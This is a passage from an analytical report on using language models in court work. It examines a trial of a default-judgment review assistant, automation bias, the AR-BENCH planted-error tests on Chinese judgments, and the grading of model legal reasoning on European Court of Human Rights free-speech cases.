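| Valid sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | No defects | 30% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the payment date, address and balance. These facts can be anywhere in a long file, so checking a cited page is much faster than finding the page unaided. Tracing the ownership of a debt takes more reasoning, and the time saved on that task was not statistically significant.

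Accuracy is misleading here, as it was for the court's decisions. Only 89 of the 1,428 answers should have been "not satisfied", so a reviewer who marked everything "satisfied" without reading the files would be right 93.8% of the time. Such a reviewer would be about as accurate as the students who used the assistant and clearly more accurate than those who didn't.

With the assistant, the students found 75 of the 89 defects instead of 67, and their false alarms fell from about 145 to about 77. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms, which mainly helps debt buyers with valid claims. Defendants benefited from the eight extra defects found, six of which were inconsistencies between the request and the complaint.

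The court might see a different mix of benefits. It seldom refuses a request, so it has few false alarms to avoid and probably more missed defects to find. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students' readiness to reject files may have hidden some of the improvement the assistant could bring in court.

There is little evidence on the most serious defects. In the 11 reviews of files that should have led to outright refusal, the students caught the problem eight times without the assistant and nine times with it. Recall fell only for the debtor's address, and that difference was also a single review.

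A slightly different selection of cases can reverse a result this small. In an earlier version of the paper *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which used 217 reviews per group, the assistant appeared to lower recall for the balance from 82% to 76%. In the later version, recall rose from 79% to 86% with the assistant.

The students also differed from court staff, who may have reviewed hundreds of similar files. The students had a detailed checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks and which may have improved their work even without the assistant. They could also spend ten minutes on a case rather than four. With less time, people without the assistant might miss more defects, which would make the assistant more useful, but people using it might also check fewer citations.

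A four-hour session cannot show what happens after months of use. The team plans a year-long study with the court, and Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding to pilot and evaluate the assistant there.

### Can citations prevent automation bias?

Worledge and colleagues found a few reviews, across several requirements, in which a student agreed with the assistant's wrong answer and a student working without it got the same question right. Students still corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

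The researchers included citations partly because earlier work suggested that explanations alone can make automation bias worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to rely on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers and more likely to rely on correct ones.

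Ease of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

Both findings support the design of the Default Assistant, but the trial did not test the citations separately, because every student in the assisted group received both recommendations and citations. A third group that received only recommendations would have shown whether the citations helped students notice mistakes.

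Citations also help less when the assistant reports that something is missing from a file. A reviewer can confirm a correctly cited sworn record of the last payment in seconds, but has to search the file to be sure that no such record exists. Under time pressure, staff might reject a valid request because the assistant overlooked a page. The plaintiff would at least learn of the refusal and could point to that page. If the assistant wrongly marks a requirement as satisfied, a defendant who never responded is unlikely to challenge the error.

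### When "satisfied" decides the case

The Default Assistant checks whether a case file meets a stated legal requirement, citing the evidence for its answer. This is not outcome prediction, because the correct answer depends on the file and the law, not on what the court later decides.

This is also much less than a review of legal reasoning. The assistant checks the plaintiff's documents before there is a judgment, so it has no judge's reasons to examine. It does not check whether the documents are true, so a debt buyer with false but consistent records could pass every check. None of the seven requirements covers whether the defendant received the lawsuit.

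In Anna Reid's case, showing that a few requirements were met would settle very little, because the tribunal would still have to hear the witnesses and decide whom to believe. In a default case, nobody contests the evidence, so the court may have nothing left to decide once a file satisfies every requirement.

Even before anyone proposed using AI, Californians disagreed about whether a judge had to check compliance with these requirements. In 2016, ten of the 15 people and organisations who commented on a draft request form thought only a judge could decide whether a debt buyer had met the requirements. The Attorney General and two public interest organisations took the same view in 2017. A judicial officer in Los Angeles, whose court handled about 800 defaults a month, replied that clerks were already capable of this kind of review, though a judge might be needed in complicated cases.

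The Judicial Council of California's advisory committee left open whether the law requires a judge to assess the evidence or whether "a clerk with a checklist could enter a default judgment". Courts already handled such requests differently. Commenters cited two very similar cases from the same debt buyer, with similar documents. A clerk in San Diego granted judgment in one, and a judge in Alameda refused it in the other.

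Riverside County's court said that a clerk can confirm that the plaintiff claims to have sued in time, but only a judicial officer can determine whether this is true. The Default Assistant both checks that the complaint gives a payment date and assesses whether sworn records support the date and whether the plaintiff sued within four years. In the Riverside court's view, that assessment is work for a judicial officer, even though it looks like one more item on the checklist.

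After a "not satisfied" mark, staff can look again, the debt buyer can correct its documents, or the court can refuse judgment. If a reviewer simply approves a full set of "satisfied" marks, the case can end, and the software has in effect decided that the defendant must pay. Stanford's project page describes the tool as meant to "augment, not replace, human review", but whether it does so depends on how staff use it. Judges often disregarded the risk scores they received, but a reviewer with four minutes per file has less chance to disagree with the software.

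The time the assistant saves could reduce this problem if staff spend it examining the evidence behind the marks, or worsen it if the court expects them to process more files. Schwartz also warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. The court could detect both problems by having experienced reviewers check a random sample of approved files without seeing the assistant's marks, and giving them the 14 minutes that the Stanford annotators needed.

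## Finding errors in finished judgments

The Default Assistant checks a plaintiff's documents before a judgment exists. In a contested case, a tool could instead check the judgment, after a judge has weighed the evidence and written the reasons. In the most cautious version of this idea, a person reasons first and a model points out gaps or errors, without writing the reasons or naming the verdict. The idea combines proposals from several people, who disagree about parts of it.

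### Who argues for each part

The main argument for letting judges reason first is that they could become "anchored" to an early answer from a machine, as Rodriguez (2025) warns in *Judging AI*. Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, tried AI tools on a voting-rights case with about 80 witnesses and nearly 1,000 exhibits. He asked one tool to draft findings only after his chambers had published its own. He suggests that judges could also use a tool to question the accuracy of a completed draft.

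*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a check for a different reason, that some judges exceed their role to serve their own ends. A model could use principles the public had agreed on to test whether a decision and its reasoning plausibly extend the precedents behind them. This check is less restrained, because finding a decision implausible comes close to naming a different one.

Kralik, the retired Los Angeles judge, thinks judges should write the essential parts of their reasons themselves. Others are more permissive. New York's advisory committee lets judges delegate drafting but not judgment and, according to Williams, wants them to validate the output independently. Rodriguez seems to have changed his practice. In his 2025 article he said he would not use AI to draft orders he would file, but Simple Justice's *What Role Should AI Play In Judging?* (2026), citing The Washington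 Post, reports that he now sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the case.

Medvedeva and McBride oppose warning judges that a draft verdict differs from a forecast. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* concludes that LLMs should support human judgment, not replace it. *Judge AI* considers having AI decide low-stakes disputes and human judges review the decisions.

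### Choices in designing a review

A court that accepts the principle still has to decide when to use the model. According to Simple Justice, Rodriguez might ask AI before a hearing to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. If Anna Reid's judge did this, the list of weaknesses could affect how the judge heard her evidence. Reviewing a completed draft avoids that problem, but a judge who has written 20 pages may be reluctant to change them. After publication, a review can help only if someone appeals or reopens the case.

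The model's remarks can be scores or questions. Rodriguez's chambers check drafts with Clearbrief, a program that scores how well the cited source supports each sentence. A low score shows the judge which sentence to check, but not what is wrong with it. A question such as "Which document gives the date of the company's decision?" is more useful, because the judge can answer it from the file and it favours neither side.

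*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic checker that uses questions to find errors in legal arguments. One call to a language model writes questions about a step in the argument, and another answers them from the legal text supplied. The checker flags the step if any answer contradicts it. The researchers added the questions because a single call missed too many invented facts.

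Another choice is which sources the model may cite. Merlin, the tool that drafted findings for Rodriguez, searched only the documents in the case. Its draft applied the same legal standard as he did, but he suspects this was because the plaintiffs, who favoured that standard, had filed more briefs. The case file may therefore be enough for checking facts, but a tool that checks points of law also needs access to legal sources outside the file.

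Finally, the effect of the AI's remarks depends on who sees them. If only the judge does, the judge can ignore a good objection without anyone knowing. If the judge's superiors see them, they can use the remarks to control the judge, as with China's deviation alerts. The parties have the strongest reason to use them. Korean Law Demystified's *Supreme Court Reverses Appellate Judgment After AI Flags Procedural Error* (2026) describes a drunk-driving case in which an AI tool analysed an appeal court's judgment and found a procedural error. The defence appealed on that ground, and South Korea's Supreme Court sent the case back. Parties can check published judgments this way, but courts normally keep drafts confidential.

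### Planted errors in 8,700 Chinese judgments

In China, prosecutors can review final judgments and ask for a retrial if they find an error. *AR-BENCH*, a set of tests from January 2026, measures whether language models could help. It contains 8,700 criminal judgments, each with a single defendant. The researchers, one of whom works for Beijing's prosecution service, planted six types of error in some of them:

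| Error | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|
| Wrong charge | Substituted an easily confused charge, with the reasons and sentence from a similar case |
| Missing charge | Kept only one of several charges, with the reasons and sentence from a similar case |
| Prison term outside the legal range | Moved the term out of the range that applied |
| Sentencing factor ignored | Deleted the factor from the reasons and moved the term towards the wrong end of the range |
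| Fixed fine outside the legal range | Changed the amount to one the law does not allow |
| Proportional fine outside the legal range | Set a fine outside the permitted multiples of the sum involved |

In one case, a man took a deposit for land he had no right to sell and borrowed money against someone else's property papers. The court convicted him of contract fraud, sentenced him to three years and six months in prison, and fined him 5,000 yuan. The altered version changes the conviction to ordinary fraud, the prison sentence to three years and nine months, and the fine to 80,000 yuan.

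The models had three tasks. In detection, they had to determine whether a judgment contained an error. In classification, they had to identify whether the main error concerned the charge, the prison term or the fine. In correction, they were given which of these was wrong and had to replace it. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100 for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Detection | Classification | Correction |
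|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 88.03 | 94.48 | 64.42 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 86.82 | 93.21 | 63.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 83.05 | 90.61 | 66.56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.14 | 89.08 | 44.68 |
| LawLLM-7B | 25.04 | 34.20 | 31.21 |

The classification scores are too high because the researchers left out answers that their scoring program could not read, and in many of these the model had failed to report an error. The best models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

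The models differed widely in how often they flagged sound judgments as faulty, though the detection scores don't show this directly. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about a fifth of the test judgments were faulty. On that assumption, Qwen3-Max caught about 86% of the faulty judgments and wrongly flagged 6% or 7% of the sound ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking caught 71% and wrongly flagged 2% or 3%. LawLLM-7B, a small model trained on legal text, wrongly flagged more than 90% of the sound judgments.

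Detection is also easier than it sounds. The models only had to answer "true" or "false", so a model got full credit for flagging a faulty judgment even if it had objected to the wrong thing. A judge would need to know what the objection was.

The answer key treats every original judgment as correct. If a court had made a real mistake, a model that flagged it would lose marks for a false alarm. The contract fraud example shows how easily this could happen. The original judgment, as printed in the paper, cites Article 244 of China's Criminal Law, which covers forced labour, instead of Article 224, which covers contract fraud. The slip may be the court's or the researchers', but a careful checker should flag it either way.

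### Why sound reasons make the task easier

The researchers also varied what Qwen3-Max could read. The scores below are again macro-F1, but they seem to come from an easier selection of cases, so they are comparable only with each other.

| What the model read | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and altered judgment | 87.09 | 86.50 |
| The same, with the original sound reasons | 95.09 | 96.01 |
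| The same, with sound reasons and the relevant law | 92.78 | 95.46 |
| The same, with flawed reasons | 91.47 | 90.93 |
| The same, with flawed reasons and wrongly cited law | 88.29 | 88.59 |

The sound reasons helped most, but they nearly reveal the answer. They explain why the original result was right, so the model only has to detect that the altered judgment does not match them. Someone reviewing a real mistake would not have these reasons. Adding the text of the law lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because long legal articles distract the model.

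Flawed reasons, the realistic case, also helped. One explanation is that reasons expose mistakes that a bare verdict hides, which would support reviewing reasoning. Another is that the researchers left clues when they copied reasons from other cases. For example, the altered fraud judgment cites Article 25, on joint crimes, although the case has only one defendant. A model could learn to spot such mismatches without getting better at finding the mistakes that judges make. This would be shortcut learning, like relying on the phrase "claimant failed to" in the employment rulings.

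*AR-BENCH* also compares Qwen3-Max with people on 150 cases and concludes that human performance "substantially exceeds" that of the models. This is true of correction, where people scored 70.10 and the model 53.81. People also scored higher in classification, with 100 to the model's 92.03, but the two were nearly equal in detection, where people scored 49.50 and the model 48.46.

The scores are probably close to 50 because all 150 judgments were faulty, although such scores would normally mean that both people and the model did badly. With no sound judgments to find, even a perfect reviewer would get a macro-F1 of (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50. The published scores would then correspond almost exactly to people detecting 147 errors and the model 141. If so, the comparison cannot show whether people or the model would raise fewer false alarms.

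### One alert in four

False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because real errors are probably rarer than one judgment in five. Suppose a court runs a checker on 1,000 judgments, 50 of them faulty, and it classifies 86% of each group correctly, which is close to GPT-5.1's average recall of 85.67% in the detection test. The checker would flag 43 faulty judgments and 133 sound ones.

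| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty judgments | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Sound judgments | 133 | 817 | 950 |
| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

Only 43 of the 176 alerts are right, or about one in four. In general, if p is the share of judgments that are faulty, r the share of faulty ones that the checker catches and s the share of sound ones that it clears,

share of alerts that are right = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)(1 − s))

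The checker could still save work. If a lawyer needs half an hour for each judgment, reading the 176 flagged ones takes 88 hours and reading all 1,000 takes 500. But the lawyer has to keep reading carefully even though three of every four flagged judgments are false alarms, and no one rereads the seven faulty judgments that the checker missed.

When errors are rare, avoiding false alarms can matter more than catching every mistake. At Kimi-K2-Thinking's approximate rates, the same 1,000 judgments would produce about 35 correct alerts and 24 false ones, so about 60% of the alerts would be right. The court would miss about eight more errors but get about 109 fewer false alarms.

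Nobody knows the true share of faulty judgments, and reversals on appeal are an imperfect measure of it. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese courts reversed about 10% to 11% of second-instance cases from 2021 to 2023. France's Court of Cassation rejected 67.5% of civil appeals from 2016 to 2025, according to *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026), so the court quashed at most about a third of the decisions it reviewed.

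These figures cover only cases that somebody thought worth appealing. The checker's alerts would be right 41% of the time if 10% of judgments were faulty, and about 75% of the time if a third were. The same tool could therefore help a lawyer choose grounds of appeal but burden a court that runs it on every judgment with false alerts.

### When correction becomes prediction

All six types of planted error in *AR-BENCH* change the charge, the prison term or the fine. To correct a wrong charge, a model has to name the right one, as in the outcome prediction tasks that researchers have set since 2018. In *AR-BENCH*, however, the model is also given a wrong charge that it can rule out.

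The researchers argue that review is closer to fact-checking than to prediction, but one of their experiments weakens that argument. They ran three older prediction models on their data. NeurJudge, from 2021, reached a macro-F1 of 84.30 on charges, although its developers built it to predict judgments, not to review them. Prison terms were much harder, and the best of the three scored only 33.46.

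Detecting errors overlaps less with predicting decisions. Suppose the law sets a fine of one to five times the sum stolen, and a thief who took 20,000 yuan is fined 150,000. The fine is unlawful because it exceeds the maximum of 100,000 yuan, and a model can establish this without knowing what fine the court should have imposed. Like the checks in Los Angeles, this one tests whether a requirement has been met.

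The correction task then requires the model to predict the court's decision again. If the original court had imposed a fine of 40,000 yuan, a model that proposes 80,000 loses marks, even though both fines are lawful. A better test would give full marks for identifying which legal limit the erroneous fine violated and leave the new amount to the judge.

A program can find other errors without considering who should win, for example by comparing a quotation with its source. According to Judge Wingate's letter, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), his chambers already had tools for this but did not use them on the faulty Mississippi order.

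When the choice is between fraud and contract fraud, a reviewer, whether human or model, can hardly say that the charge is wrong without having a better one in mind. A model can still keep to its role by identifying a fact the judge overlooked, such as the existence of a contract, and raising the question of whether it affects the charge.

### A verifier that leads to a verdict

*LegalReasoner* comes closer to reviewing reasons because it checks each step of an argument, but the system produces that argument itself to reach a judgment. It identifies the points in dispute, reasons through them one step at a time and has a second language model verify each step. The researchers collected 58,130 Hong Kong cases and used half of them to train the system.

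The verifier's training data gave each step three scores. One measured whether the step fitted the facts and followed legal logic, and another whether it moved the argument towards a judgment. The third, called "potential", came from letting a model complete the argument many times from that point:

potential = completions that reach the court's actual decision ÷ all completions

The step's overall score is the lowest of the three scores. If it falls below a set threshold, the system assigns the step to one of eight error types and tries to repair it. For example, if the step doesn't match the facts, the system searches the case materials for evidence that supports it.

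Taking the lowest score makes the verifier stricter than methods that keep any explanation reaching the court's decision, because a step that misstates the evidence gets a low score even if it leads to that decision. But an accurate step can also get a low score. Suppose Reid lost, and a step correctly observes that the company had tolerated her lateness for months. If only two of ten completions from that step end in her defeat, its potential is 0.2. The verifier is trained to treat an accurate and relevant observation as a mistake because it helps the losing side.

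This makes sense for a system that the paper says is meant to "function as a judge". Its agreement with the Hong Kong courts was 80.27%, compared with 72.37% for a model the researchers trained without the verifier. The same training would be a serious flaw in a system for reviewing a judge's draft, because the best objections often point away from the court's conclusion.

### Real reversals and right results

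Planted errors are convenient because the researchers know where they are, but real errors may be harder to find. *AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pairs the first judgment with the result of the appeal in 10,000 Chinese civil cases. Appeal courts had reversed half of these judgments. The models had to predict whether the appeal court would reverse the judgment and, if so, whether for an error of fact, an error of law or both.

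In cases without new information on appeal, the models received the first judgment and the appellant's demands, and the best of the 20 models reached a macro-F1 of 44.57. In cases with new information, they also received the appeal court's account of the facts, and the best score was 57.40. Part of that improvement may come from leakage, because the appeal court wrote its account after deciding the case.

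All 20 models failed on the same 401 cases, all of them reversals. In 83% of them, the error was one of law. Some depended on an interest-rate limit that changes over time, and others on whether an arrangement was a loan or a partnership. A court that ran several of these models side by side would still have missed all 401.

These scores are far below the 88.03 for planted errors, but the comparison is rough because the models were older, the cases were civil, and there were more possible answers. The task was also partly unfair as a test of review, because predicting a reversal is still predicting an outcome, in this case the higher court's decision. If a party produces a new recording on appeal, the higher court may reverse even if the first judge made no mistake on the evidence available at the time.

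Yang and colleagues' system identifies the disputed issues, finds the relevant law, predicts whether the appeal court will reverse, and then writes the appeal judgment. Its best version predicted the result correctly in 67.24% of cases. Appeal courts upheld the first judgment in 89.3% of cases in the whole collection, so if the test cases had the same mix, always predicting "upheld" would have been more accurate.

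None of these tests covers a judgment that reaches the right result for bad reasons. Mishra and colleagues list this error as a right conclusion from false premises. Suppose Reid's tribunal rules against her because it thinks a text message is too informal to count as a report. That is wrong in law, but the result is still right because the evidence shows that the company had already decided to dismiss her. A forecast of the outcome would match the ruling and so would not reveal the mistake, but a review of the reasons could reveal it before other workers lost their cases because of it.

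Their checker gives some evidence that models can do this kind of work. On 120 arguments that language models wrote in answer to exam questions about American civil procedure, it detected 84% to 91% of the flawed steps and cleared 86% to 94% of the sound ones, depending on which model wrote the argument. The questions came with the relevant rules. To repeat the test on judges' drafts, researchers would need lawyers to mark the flaws, because *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found that model graders agree only weakly with trained people.

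## Grading a model's legal reasoning on free-speech cases from Strasbourg

A model that reviews judgments has to recognise good legal reasoning, and so do the people who test it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study from the University of Copenhagen, tried to measure reasoning separately from results. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and give its reasons, which law students then graded.

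### Four steps to a ruling

All the cases concerned Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. The article allows some restrictions. The Court uses four steps to test whether a restriction, such as a country's fine on a journalist for publishing a minister's medical records, is allowed.

1. *Interference.* Did the state restrict the journalist's expression? If it did not, there is no violation.
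2. *Lawfulness.* Does the fine have a basis in national law? If it has none, there is a violation and the test ends here.
3. *Legitimate aim.* Does the fine serve an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, preventing crime or protecting other people's rights? If it serves none, there is a violation.
4. *Necessity.* Is the fine "necessary in a democratic society"? The Court asks whether it met a pressing social need, whether the authorities gave good enough reasons and whether a milder measure would have worked.

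The last step involves the most weighing of competing interests. The Court also leaves national authorities some discretion in this weighing, which it calls their margin of appreciation.

### What the students graded

The researchers collected 30 cases published since April 2025. Like the earlier Strasbourg studies, they took the facts from finished judgments, so this was not forecasting. GPT-5.4 also received the relevant national law and the numbers of the earlier cases that the Court had cited, which nobody could have known before the judgment. The model had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

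It did this under three prompts. The plain prompt gave no method. The expert prompt gave a legal expert's description of the four steps. The guide prompt included the Court's official guide to Article 10 and instructed the model to work out a method from it.

Three senior law students with training in the Court's case law graded answers for 22 of the cases. They saw the facts, the Court's own reasons and two of the three answers side by side. They noted whether each step was present and scored its completeness from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. Some cases came up more than once, so there were 60 graded answers in all. Three language models graded answers by the same rules.

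| Prompt | Steps present | Completeness, students | Completeness, model graders | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Always "violation" | – | – | – | 17 of 22 (77%) |

The expert prompt produced the most complete reasons, and all three students ranked the prompts in the same order. The expert prompt also produced the shortest answers, so the model did not get better marks by writing more.

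Part of the improvement came from the test's design, because the expert prompt described the same four steps that the students marked. With the plain prompt, the model sometimes skipped a step, usually lawfulness. The steps it did include averaged about 3.95 ÷ 0.96 = 4.11, so skipped steps explain roughly a third of the gap between 3.95 and 4.45. The rest came from fuller treatment of each step.

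The researchers conclude that the model's analyses are complete in structure but shallow in substance. The average score of 4.45 out of 5 does not suggest shallowness, and they base that criticism more on their close reading of individual answers than on the scores.

### Better reasons without better predictions

The study's central finding is that the quality of the reasons was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was correct. Across the 60 graded answers, the correlation between completeness and a correct prediction was r = 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for completeness, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20.

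The small number of cases leaves a wide margin of error. If the 60 answers were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.33. Because they come from only 22 cases, a range of about −0.35 to 0.49 is more realistic, and that range includes moderately strong correlations. The scores also cluster near the top of the scale, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

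Even fewer predictions were wrong. The published comparisons imply that GPT-5.4 got the same five cases wrong under the expert and guide prompts, and four of those five under the plain one. These figures are consistent with the model predicting a violation in every case under the two longer prompts, though other patterns would also fit. If it did predict a violation every time, whether a prediction was correct would depend only on how the Court had ruled, and the correlation could not show whether good reasoning leads to good predictions.

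There is a case against using accuracy to measure reasoning even without that correlation. A program that always answers "violation" and gives no reasons scores 77%, the same as GPT-5.4 with its best reasons, though any of the students could tell the two apart.

A different weakness of the students' scores is that they measure completeness against the Court's own reasons, so a model that found a better argument might get no credit for it. The students do not seem to have marked answers down just for reaching the opposite result, since the wrong predictions scored almost as well as the right ones.

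### A prisoner's printouts

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025) shows what the researchers mean by shallow reasoning. A man was serving a sentence for membership of what the Turkish authorities call an armed terrorist organisation. In December 2018 his wife posted him 61 pages printed from the internet, which he said contained physiotherapy exercises and material for a course in real-estate management. The prison withheld them because of the general risks of internet printouts, and its decision did not discuss what the pages contained.

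GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under all three prompts. Its reasoning was that the prison had applied a nearly automatic ban, that nobody had identified a dangerous passage, and that staff could have checked the pages one by one.

The Court found no violation. It reasoned that printouts do not go through the checks that published books do, that they might carry messages between members of an organisation, and that reading large volumes of them could overwhelm prison staff. Ní Chinnéide (2025), in *Procedural and substantive deference*, describes this administrative burden as the main ground for the ruling.

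GPT-5.4 recommended checking every page but did not address how much work that would be across a prison system. Paragraph 23 of the facts it was given quotes an earlier ruling in which Turkey's Constitutional Court relied on this burden, and the Strasbourg court cites that paragraph. None of the model's three answers cites it, although GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs per case on average, compared with the Strasbourg court's 13. The two answers that the researchers discuss each scored 2 out of 5 on necessity.

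Disagreeing with the Court does not by itself show shallow reasoning. The judges split four to three (Völkerrechtsblog, *Blanket Bans behind Bars*, 2025), and the three dissenters made many of the same points as GPT-5.4. They objected that the ban applied regardless of what the documents said and made no exception for education or health. They reached the same conclusion as the model, but they also answered the best argument against it, which was the burden on prisons. They accepted that this burden was relevant and explained that the Turkish courts had never weighed it against the prisoner's right to receive information.

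The model's use of precedent has a flaw that either side could have spotted. All three answers cite *Animal Defenders International*, a case about a British ban on political advertising, to argue that documents should be examined individually. The majority in *Tergek* cites it for nearly the opposite point, that a general rule can be more practical than case-by-case checks. The dissenters cite it as a contrast, because the legislature in that case had weighed the competing interests carefully. GPT-5.4 had received only the number of *Animal Defenders International*, not its text. An automatic check in the study confirmed that every paragraph of the facts the model cited existed, but did not test whether the precedents supported the model's points.

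Some of the criticism of GPT-5.4 is less fair. According to its answer to the expert prompt, the facts strongly suggested that the restriction was unlawful, but the answer then went on to the next step instead of ending the test there. The Copenhagen researchers rightly call this vague. However, the Court accepted the restriction as lawful because neither side disputed it, and this information was not available to the model. The dissenting judges also seriously doubted the legal basis.

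The researchers also fault the model for relying on a Turkish judge's ruling that the Constitutional Court had overturned. According to the facts they reproduce, that ruling concerned an earlier letter from the prisoner's sister, and the prison eventually delivered its contents. The Constitutional Court later rejected a complaint about the delay. A better criticism is that much of the model's answers dealt with the sister's letter, while the Strasbourg court assessed only one from his wife.

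The correct answer to this case is provisional, because a panel of judges sent the case to the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, in September 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025). If the Grand Chamber finds a violation, all three of GPT-5.4's predictions will become correct. Its accuracy will then rise to 82% or 86%, depending on the prompt, but its reasons will still be as one-sided as before.

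### Can models do the grading?

Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers often use models instead. The Copenhagen researchers compared model grading with human grading. The first two rows of the table give Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The other rows give rank correlations with the students' average score.

| Comparison | Completeness | Conciseness |
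|---|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Model graders with one another | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 with students | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with students | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with students | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The model graders agreed with one another more than with the students on completeness. The researchers warn that the models may share a pattern of their own, so agreement among them could look like confirmation when they are all making the same mistake. The models hardly agreed even with one another on conciseness.

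The students' scores are a shaky standard for judging the models, though. If α is taken as a rough measure of one student's reliability, the reliability of the average of three students is

3α ÷ (1 + 2α) = 0.27 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.23

Even a grader that measured completeness perfectly would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 ≈ 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks less weak. The study therefore gives no good evidence that models can replace human graders, but it does not show that they grade badly either. The same noise would also make any link between good reasoning and correct predictions look weaker than it is.

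The students often agreed, despite the low alphas. Their completeness scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but the score corrected for chance was only 0.14. Just over 98% of the steps were present, so chance alone would produce about 97% agreement.

In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem and chose a different correction, Gwet's AC1. If a share q of the answers is "yes", the usual method estimates chance agreement as q² + (1 − q)², while Gwet's estimates it as 2q(1 − q). For the students in Copenhagen, Gwet's method would give a chance agreement of about 3% instead of 97%, and a corrected agreement of about 0.97 instead of 0.14. Because so few steps were missing, neither corrected figure shows whether the students could reliably notice a missing one. Testing that would require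 many bad answers, such as those with planted errors in *AR-BENCH*.

*LP-Eval* suggests a way to improve model graders. In the study, language models read decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union and stated the legal rule in each passage. Legal experts helped design a marking scheme in which the grader first checks whether the statement has the necessary parts, then scores qualities such as conciseness and faithfulness to the source, and finally gives an overall mark. When the model GPT-OSS followed this scheme, its agreement with two legally trained annotators was 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.85 when it gave only an overall mark.

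These figures use Gwet's method, so they are not comparable with the alphas from Copenhagen. GPT-OSS had also written half of the 100 statements it graded, and two smaller models were useless as graders because they gave every statement top marks.

The annotators gave statements drawn from well-known cases an average of 2.66 out of 3, and those from recent cases 2.35. GPT-OSS's scores showed no significant difference between the two groups, even with the marking scheme. The gap in the annotators' scores was mainly in conciseness and in how well a statement could stand apart from its source. Faithfulness was almost the same in both groups, so GPT-OSS failed to detect a difference in drafting rather than legal errors.

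*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* describes a Polish exam in which model graders' assessments also often differed from those of the official examining committee.

### Graders that fill in missing steps

One reason to distrust a model grader is that it may fill in a missing premise as it reads an argument. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 900 artificial logic puzzles, in which a computer can check whether each step is valid. In one solution, a model drew a conclusion from two true facts but left out a rule that the conclusion also required. The model graders accepted the step, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. A grader also made the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid step that combined several inferences.

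The researchers' checker used a language model only to translate each step into formal logic. A theorem-proving program then tested whether the step followed from the premises it cited. The checker agreed with human annotators on up to 98.8% of steps, compared with 77% to 87% for ordinary model graders. The annotators were four of the paper's co-authors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

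Filling gaps in an argument would be a serious fault in a tool that reviews judgments. Suppose the argument in a draft judgment is that Anna Reid's report about the brakes caused her dismissal, because the company dismissed her two weeks later. This conclusion also depends on the company not already planning to dismiss her for lateness, and a grader that assumes this will approve the step that most needs an objection.

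The theorem prover would not easily solve this problem in court. The puzzles include every premise, while judges leave many unstated because everyone accepts them. Translating "necessary in a democratic society" into a formula would not determine what is necessary. A prover could show that the causal step in Reid's case is incomplete, but someone would still have to decide whether the evidence supports the missing premise.

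### Describing arguments without scoring them

Researchers can also use a model to study legal reasoning without grading it or predicting who wins. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* to test the common claim that courts in Central and Eastern Europe are formalistic. In their example, a lawyer in hospital files an appeal one day after a 15-day deadline. A formalistic judge dismisses the appeal because the law contains no exception, while another judge might accept it because of the rule's purpose and the unfairness of dismissing it.

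The researchers had law students label eight types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts, then trained models to find the same types. The table gives the students' agreement in each of the two parts of the labelling, again as a version of Krippendorff's alpha. It also gives the F1-score on each type for the model that did best overall.

| Type of argument | Agreement between annotators | Model's F1 |
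|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | 0.95, 0.94 | 79.5 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94, 0.90 | 63.9 |
| Principles and values | 0.76, 0.65 | 74.8 |
| History of the law | 0.68, 0.80 | 36.2 |
| Purpose of the law | 0.63, 0.65 | 55.1 |
| Wording of the law | 0.54, 0.28 | 57.6 |
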